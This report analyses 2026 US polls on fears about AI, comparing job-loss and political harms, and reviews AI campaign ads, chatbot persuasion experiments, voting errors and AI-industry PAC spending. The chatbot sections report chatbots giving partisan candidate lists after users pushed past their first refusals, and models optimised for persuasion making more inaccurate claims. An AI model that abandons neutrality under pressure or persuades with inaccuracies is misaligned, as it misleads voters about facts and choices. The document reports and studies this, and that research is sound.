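"Fear about AI and jobs" can mean worry about one's own job, an expectation that the country will have fewer jobs, or a belief that the economy will suffer. Poll percentages differ greatly depending on which of these is measured.

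Worry about one's own job is the least common. The 27% that Saad reported from Gallup was for technology in general. The Quinnipiac University Poll found a similar figure for AI in March 2026, with 30% of employed adults very or somewhat concerned about it making their jobs obsolete.

The figure rises when the question also covers cuts to hours or pay. YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between March 31 and April 2. Of those with jobs, 36% were very or somewhat concerned about losing their job or having their hours or salary cut because of AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% of all adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours reduced, but 30% of adults weren't working. Among those who were working, about 41% were worried.

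The share of people worried about job loss rises further when a poll also asks about others. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026, 53% worried that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A household can have several workers, and a retired person can worry about a son or daughter who lives at home.

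The highest percentages are for predictions about the whole country. In June, 71% of the 3,488 respondents to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey said AI would lead to fewer US jobs, with a margin of error of ±1.8 points. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce US jobs over the next ten years.

| What the question was about | Poll | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
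| Technology making their own job obsolete | Saad | Workers | 27% |
| AI making their own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll | Employed adults | 30% |
| Losing their job, hours or pay to AI | YouGov | Employed citizens | 36% |
| Fewer jobs in their own industry | YouGov | Employed citizens | 41% |
| Someone in the household out of work | The Star | All adults | 53% |
| A negative impact on employment and jobs | Annenberg Public Policy Center | All adults | 58% |
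| Fewer jobs in the US | YouGov | All citizens | 64% |
| Fewer job opportunities for people | Quinnipiac University Poll | All adults | 70% |
| Fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | Pew Research Center | All adults | 71% |
| Fewer US jobs over 10 years | Gallup | All adults | 79% |

All these figures are from 2026, so differences between the questions account for most of the range from 27% to 79%. Chapman's workforce item, at 47.3% or less, falls in the middle. Like the prediction questions, it is about the whole country, but it measures fear rather than expectations.

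Even questions with nearly the same meaning can get different results because of how pollsters treat people who aren't sure. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer to its question about US jobs, and 18% chose it. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked a similar question by phone, only 5% didn't know or didn't answer. Without these people, YouGov's share would rise from 64% to 78% and Quinnipiac's from 70% to 74%, making YouGov's the higher of the two.

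Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out. That may be true, but the answers don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs in the country, but nine in ten workers would keep theirs.

People can also reasonably expect AI to reduce jobs without harming the economy, since it could raise output and profits while companies employ fewer people. In Annenberg's spring survey, 38% expected AI to have a negative impact on the economy, 20 points below the summer figure for jobs.

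These two subjects were in the opposite order in Chapman's survey. Some people may think a damaged economy is less likely than job losses but find it more frightening. The wording of the two items may also have contributed to the difference. A poll in which most people predict job losses doesn't show that they fear job losses more than anything else AI might do.

### How the question format can change the order

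Pollsters can ask people to rate each harm separately, choose the harms that worry them most, or say what they expect to happen. Depending on the format, the same opinions can result in either politics or jobs ranking first.

The 100 people below are invented. "Bigger fear" is the one each person would choose if a pollster made them pick between job losses and harm to politics.

| People | Fear of job losses | Fear of harm to politics | Bigger fear | Expect job losses? | Expect harm to politics? |
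|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Very afraid | Afraid | Jobs | Yes | Yes |
| 17 | Slightly afraid | Very afraid | Politics | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | Afraid | Slightly afraid | Jobs | No | No |
| 20 | Slightly afraid | Not afraid | Jobs | Yes | No |
| 18 | Not afraid | Not afraid | Neither | No | No |

Chapman would count everyone who was afraid or very afraid, which gives 52 people for politics (35 + 17) and 45 for jobs (35 + 10). That puts politics ahead, but every other way of counting puts jobs first.

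| What the pollster counts | Jobs | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Afraid or very afraid | 45% | 52% |
| At least slightly afraid | 82% | 62% |
| Very afraid | 35% | 17% |
| The bigger fear | 65% | 17% |
| Expects it to happen | 72% | 52% |

The 35 people in the top row make the most difference. They are afraid of both harms, so a rating question counts them for both, but when they have to choose, they all choose jobs. The 20 people who are only slightly afraid for jobs also matter, because Chapman's cutoff leaves them out even though they would pick jobs as their bigger fear. They aren't afraid of harm to politics at all.

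These numbers show only that such a reversal is possible. People could just as well pick politics more often than jobs, if most of those who feared both harms feared the harm to politics more.

A question that asks for a top three works similarly. If everyone were very afraid of AI harming politics but ranked it fourth, it would get no picks. The format also limits the average percentage. When Anthropic measured hopes for AI, it asked people to choose their top three from a list of 17. If everyone chose three, the shares added up to 300% and averaged about 18%, so curing diseases, at 48%, was far above average. When people rate each item separately, every item can get more than half. For this reason, Anthropic warned readers not to compare its figures for hopes with those for fears.

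Ratings and choices can differ widely, even within one poll. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when respondents were asked which concerned them more, 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm. The questions aren't identical, but many people who were concerned about AI as a threat in itself must have been more concerned about people using it to do harm.

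Jobs don't always come first when people choose their biggest concern about AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* described a Politico poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. The options offered affect results like these. Two of them were about electricity, which split the votes of people worried about power supplies, but electricity costs still came first.

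Polls also find less fear when they ask about feelings instead of harms. YouGov's survey, which ended on April 2, asked people to pick all the words on a list that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". That same month, 51.9% told Chapman they were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process. Many of them would probably not have described themselves as scared of AI in general.

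People in Anthropic's survey could flag as many harms as they wanted, so limited choices can't explain why jobs led. The low cutoff could be part of the reason. In the invented example, counting people who are slightly afraid moves jobs from second place to first, and mild worry about AI and work is common.

Chapman's 2026 data file could show whether jobs would overtake politics with a different cutoff, either one that includes people who were slightly afraid or one that includes only those who were very afraid. It would be harder to work out which harm people would have picked if they had to choose between the two. With only four possible answers, many respondents will have given both items the same rating, so their answers don't show which one they fear more.

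### Concern is widespread, but not every measure is rising

The polls agree much more closely on how common concern about AI is. In Quinnipiac's March poll of 1,397 adults, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Scripps News reported that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's poll thought AI was developing too fast, as did about two-thirds of the 5,119 adults Pew Research Center surveyed in February. Far fewer people, 31% in Pew's survey, expected AI to have a negative effect on them personally, while 40% expected it to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years.

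Whether concern is rising depends on the question and the starting year.

| Measure | Poll | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| AI may make own job obsolete | Quinnipiac University Poll | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025) | 53% (September 2026) |
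| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | Gallup | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs | Pew Research Center | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew Research Center | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |

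Pessimism about jobs has clearly grown, with three pollsters finding increases of six to 14 points. The evidence on views of AI as a whole is less consistent. Quinnipiac's measure of harm in daily life rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026 and then barely changed. Gallup's measure of harm rose by eight points in a year, but only to about its 2023 level of 40%. Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved since 2023, and the small fall in Annenberg's could be due to chance.

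Fear of job losses and expectation of them may even have moved in opposite directions. The share of people in Chapman's survey who feared AI replacing workers fell slightly between 2025 and 2026, perhaps by chance, while Gallup and Quinnipiac found more people expecting job losses. People can become less afraid of a danger as they get used to it, even if they also come to think it more likely.

None of the measures in the table is about elections or politics, so the table can't show whether fear of political harm is gaining on fear about jobs.

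## What political harms might people have had in mind, and have they happened?

Chapman didn't ask respondents which harms they had in mind, and its broad wording could cover many. Polls on specific uses of AI suggest faked videos of candidates were a common worry. Campaigns ran such videos in the 2026 midterms, though most of the known spending on AI ads came after Chapman's April fieldwork. Chatbots gave wrong answers about voting in several tests, and experiments show they can change political opinions. Political committees linked to AI companies also spent tens of millions of dollars. But no published study appears to show that any of this changed who won an election in 2026.

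### What polls on specific uses suggest

Before Chapman began its survey, 85% of Americans in a Marist University poll of March 2–4, 2026, thought AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Deepfakes, in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, were also in the news. The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* covered their use by campaigns in late March.

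The more detailed polls came after Chapman's fieldwork, so they are only indirect evidence of what people were thinking in April. In May, 74% of Verasight's respondents wanted campaigns to disclose the use of AI in their messages. In October, *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics* (Greenwood, 2026) reported on a survey that the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) foundation had commissioned of 1,568 likely voters. The table shows how many called each use of AI by a campaign unacceptable.

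| Use of AI | Without a disclosure notice | With a notice |
|---|---|---|
| A video of an opponent saying something they never said | 95% | 93% |
| A voice that sounds like the campaign's own candidate | 84% | 80% |
| Fundraising emails and text messages | 51% | 46% |

Most people want campaigns to disclose their use of AI, but labeling a faked video would satisfy almost none of the people who object to it.

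Nearly all likely voters rejected faked videos of opponents, but only about half of adults told Chapman they were afraid of AI harming politics. People can object to fakes without being afraid, so disapproval can't explain why only some people are afraid.

*43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign* (Rafferty, 2026) reported in mid-October that 43% of voters in a Scripps News/Talker Research poll said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. That is a poor measure of how many people the ads deceived. The true figure could be higher, because voters can report only the deceptions they later discovered. It could also be lower, if some people counted a moment's confusion or blamed AI for an ad made without it.

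### Fabricated and undisclosed ads

In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican, Ken Paxton, showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon. The fake Talarico also delivered a monologue on God and gender that the real Talarico never gave. Rogelberg (2026) described the ad in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* and reported that Talarico accused its makers of lying.

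Viewers may believe the candidate really said the words. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that a fake may also influence voters who recognize it as AI. They know the candidate didn't say those exact words, but may still come away thinking the candidate holds such views.

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI ads throughout the campaign. The first three rows below are its cumulative totals. The last row is from *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter for the figure.

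| Date of the count or report | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | – |
| September 4 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% |
| October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | 73% |
| November 12 | – | $187 million | – |

Wesleyan had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the whole 2024 campaign. PolitiFact cited a November 2025 study that found campaigns were still wary of generative AI because they expected a bad reaction from the press and the public. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had helped make the practice normal.

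Researchers had identified only about a tenth of the $187 million by late May, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). Some ads they found later may have run before then. Even so, the many AI ads in the fall can't explain what people told Chapman in April. News coverage and expectations are more likely explanations.

Republicans ran 81% of the ads in Wesleyan's October count and Democrats ran 12%, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). Rogelberg reported that Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending. Deck wrote that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but that figure is closer to Wesleyan's figure for the Republican share of spending.

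All these totals are probably too low, because nobody can reliably spot every use of AI. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) identified AI ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for visual signs of AI. Searching for disclaimers makes labeled ads easier to find, so the true share of AI ads without a label is probably above 73%. Following the news favors controversial ads, so deepfakes may be less common among all AI ads than among those on the list.

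An ad without a label isn't necessarily deceptive. Wesleyan's count includes ads that used AI in place of stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and the published figures don't show how many of the 220 made someone appear to say something they didn't. Leaving out a label usually isn't illegal either. Federal law doesn't require one, and Greenwood reported that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer. FiftyPlusOne noted that many state laws apply only in the last 60 or 90 days before an election, and that most cover only ads that show a candidate doing or saying something they didn't.

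The sums are small compared with total spending on political ads. The tracking firm AdImpact projected $11.6 billion for the cycle, according to TV Technology's *2026 Election Cycle to Hit Record $11.6 Billion Ad Spend*. The $187 million would be 1.6% of that.

Given the spending on AI ads, many voters probably saw them. But the spending doesn't show that the ads changed what any viewers thought, let alone that they changed enough votes to alter a result. The experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* don't show this either, because they tested whether deception hurts the party that uses it, not whether voters believe the deception.

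### Persuasion by chatbots

A chatbot can answer each of a voter's particular doubts, which a television ad can't do. David Rand, who co-wrote the two largest studies of persuasion by AI, both published in December 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that chatbots persuade because they offer factual claims and are "just good clear explainers".

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), published in *Nature*, reports experiments that Lin and colleagues ran during three national election campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, and measured support before and after. In the United States, about 2,300 people took part before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale,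 roughly four times the usual effect of video ads tested in earlier elections. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opposing voters were about 10 points, perhaps because people there had less fixed opinions of the candidates than Americans had of Trump.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a chatbot persuasive in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). They had 76,977 people in Britain talk with 19 language models about 707 political issues. Tailoring the arguments to the individual or using a larger model made little difference. Extra training that rewarded persuasive replies made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. A 51% increase would turn an 8-point shift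 in opinion into one of about 12 points.

The most effective instruction was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, but it also made the chatbots less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Lin and colleagues also found inaccurate claims, and chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more of them in all three countries. This is a serious problem for voters who judge a chatbot by how well informed it sounds.

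The experiments are good evidence that the chatbots persuaded people, because random assignment rules out persuadable people having chosen to talk to them, but they are weak evidence about ordinary life. Researchers told the chatbots to argue for one side and paid participants to talk to them for several minutes. A voter who dislikes a candidate would rarely choose to spend that long with the candidate's chatbot. A shift of 3.9 points in support doesn't mean that 3.9% of people changed their vote, since most will have moved a little without switching candidates.

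Consumer chatbots are supposed to stay politically neutral, but they don't always. For McQue's (2026) story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR tested five chatbots on New York races, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that all five refused at first to recommend candidates. After two or three more prompts, some of which said that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their views. None gave the independent a list.

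OpenAI replied that the test was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said its chatbot Claude had framed its lists as answers to the criteria in the prompts. It also said that users asked for advice on whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude during one week of September. A list that matches a liberal with liberal candidates probably changes few votes in a race for governor. It could matter more in a contest for state assembly or comptroller, where many voters don't know the names.

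A campaign can also try to influence a neutral chatbot from outside. According to Bot Mutiny, campaigns and influence operations are writing web content hoping that chatbots will repeat it. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) have shown that this can work on subjects with few reliable sources, which they call data voids (ISD, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Local races are often data voids.

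The same ability to explain things clearly can help voters. Macdonald (2026) described three experiments by Semra Sevi and colleagues at the University of Toronto with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who didn't identify with a party. Talking with a chatbot about where the parties stood on their own priorities had large effects on what they knew. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used a neutral chatbot said they were more likely to vote and felt more warmly toward supporters of the other party. These results are evidence against harm, although people who say they will vote don't always do so.

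### Wrong voting information

A chatbot can do harm without persuading anyone, by getting voting rules wrong. If it gives a registration deadline later than the real one, a voter who trusts it may register too late to vote. Such mistakes are easy to make because the rules differ between states, and often between counties, and change from one election to the next.

McQue's story also covered a test by the consulting firm Dewey Square Group of seven AI products, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the answers to questions about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of all answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example about the day of the election or a required step. One answer from Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

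According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. If each product answered the same number of questions, the other four products (Perplexity and three from Google) averaged about 7% wrong or outdated answers.

Anthropic objected that the researchers had accessed Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had gotten similar results from the developer and web versions. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

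Other tests have found error rates from zero to more than a third.

| Test | Period | Products tested | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google AI | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google AI | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government | Published May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok | Nearly 36% |
| McQue | October 2026 | Seven products | 13.9% |

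These figures don't show a trend, because the researchers asked different questions. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covered routine matters such as registration, polling places and who was running, and its second round covered three states. Forum AI's study, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), covered news as well as elections. A question about a current controversy gives a chatbot more chances to get a detail wrong.

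A correct answer can still leave a voter badly informed. In the round where States United found no errors, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time when asked who was running for governor. It mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its answers. During the study, Google AI stopped writing summaries for many election questions and showed only links, which removed the risk of false statements but also the explanation.

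All four tests measured what chatbots told researchers. The number of voters who received such answers depends on how many asked. In the AAPC Foundation's survey, 11% of likely voters had used an AI tool for election information at some point in the cycle, and 4% had done so in the past month. If each of the 11% had asked one question about voting logistics, with the 5.9% risk of a misleading answer, about six or seven in every 1,000 likely voters would have received one.

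That estimate is crude. It is too high if most of those people asked about candidates rather than deadlines, and too low if they asked many questions. It also leaves out AI summaries on search pages. About four in ten likely voters said they had gotten election information from one, and only 53% of those knew that AI wrote it. Many people who saw a wrong date will also have seen the right one elsewhere. None of the tests checked whether anyone missed their chance to vote because of a chatbot, so the harm is plausible but unmeasured.

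### Money from the AI industry

AI companies can also affect politics by paying for campaign ads. They have an interest in who sits in Congress, because Congress may decide how strictly to regulate them. Some of Chapman's respondents may have had this in mind, although the same spending by oil companies or banks would have the same effect.

Much of the spending goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. ArcaMax reported that one network of super PACs had links to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, and that they were among the biggest spenders of the midterms so far. By June 2026 the two networks had spent more than $37 million. That was nearly twice the spending on ads made with AI that Wesleyan had identified by late May, though such ads are the kind of harm that received far more attention in the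 polls.

The committees had bland names, such as Jobs and Democracy PAC and American Mission, and the ads ArcaMax quoted didn't mention AI. One told Utah voters that Trump trusted their Republican representative, Celeste Maloy. Another praised Oregon's Democratic representative Val Hoyle for standing up to drug companies. A voter who saw either ad would have had little reason to suspect the AI industry had paid for it.

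Hoyle won the primary, but sitting members of Congress usually do, so the victory doesn't show whether the ad had any effect. The influence might also come after the election, in ways the results wouldn't show. A representative who has benefited from a network's money, or who fears that the network will support an opponent next time, may hesitate to vote for a law it opposes.

### Has AI changed any election results?

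The 2024 presidential election offers some evidence that the fear is overstated. Days after New Hampshire voters received a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI voices in such calls. Sixteen states passed laws on AI. Yet by December, Tuquero (2024), in *‘Not the AI election’*, concluded that AI had not defined the campaign. This is only modest reassurance about 2026, because campaigns barely used AI ads in 2024.

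A stronger argument comes from arithmetic. Someone who switches candidates takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the effect on the margin of victory is:

change in margin = 2 × share of voters exposed × share of those who switch

Suppose the 11% of likely voters who used AI for election information had all talked with a chatbot that favored the same candidate, and 2% of them had switched to that candidate as a result. The margin would have moved by 2 × 0.11 × 0.02, or about 0.4 percentage points, which would change the winner only in a very close race. The 2% is a guess, but even at 5% the change would be 1.1 points. Chatbots also don't all favor one side, so opposing effects would partly cancel out.

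Some evidence also suggests that chatbots resist manipulation better than their critics expect. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) described an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false stories spread by foreign states, and did better than ordinary search engines. AI summaries on search pages did worse than search engines but still pushed back more often than not. Voters are also wary of AI tools. In the AAPC Foundation's survey, only 1% named them as their most credible source of election information.

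Campaigns use AI mostly for routine tasks. *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* (Greenwood, 2026) reported in June that, of 68 campaign professionals surveyed, 77% used AI to increase production and about two-thirds used it for research and monitoring the news. Fewer used it to make ads (53%) or target voters (23%). The sample was small and self-selected, so the exact percentages mean little, but deepfakes are clearly a small part of what campaigns do with AI.

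None of this proves that AI had no effect. A shift of 0.4 points is far too small for an ordinary poll to detect, and nobody can rerun an election without the AI ads. Researchers could look for larger effects by comparing similar districts with and without such ads, but campaigns buy ads where races are close, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Any effect on the 2026 results was probably small in most races and could have mattered in a few.

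People who take the fear seriously can argue that lost trust is itself a harm, regardless of results. Ridout told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop believing anything, which makes it hard to vote based on facts. Candidates also have to spend time denying things they never said, as Talarico had to do in Texas. And because convincing fakes exist, dishonest candidates can dismiss a genuine recording as AI.

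This argument is persuasive, but there is still little evidence for it. Only a minority of adults told AP-NORC that it is easy to know what is true, but AI can't be the only reason, since Americans distrusted campaign messages long before anyone could fake a video in minutes. The 43% who said AI ads had fooled them may have become more careful viewers or may have given up on telling real from fake, and the poll doesn't show which. To find out, researchers could show some people a deepfake, tell them afterward that it was fake, and then test whether they believed a genuine video of a different candidate less than people who had seen no deepfake. If they did, an ad could damage an election even if it won no votes for the campaign that paid for it.
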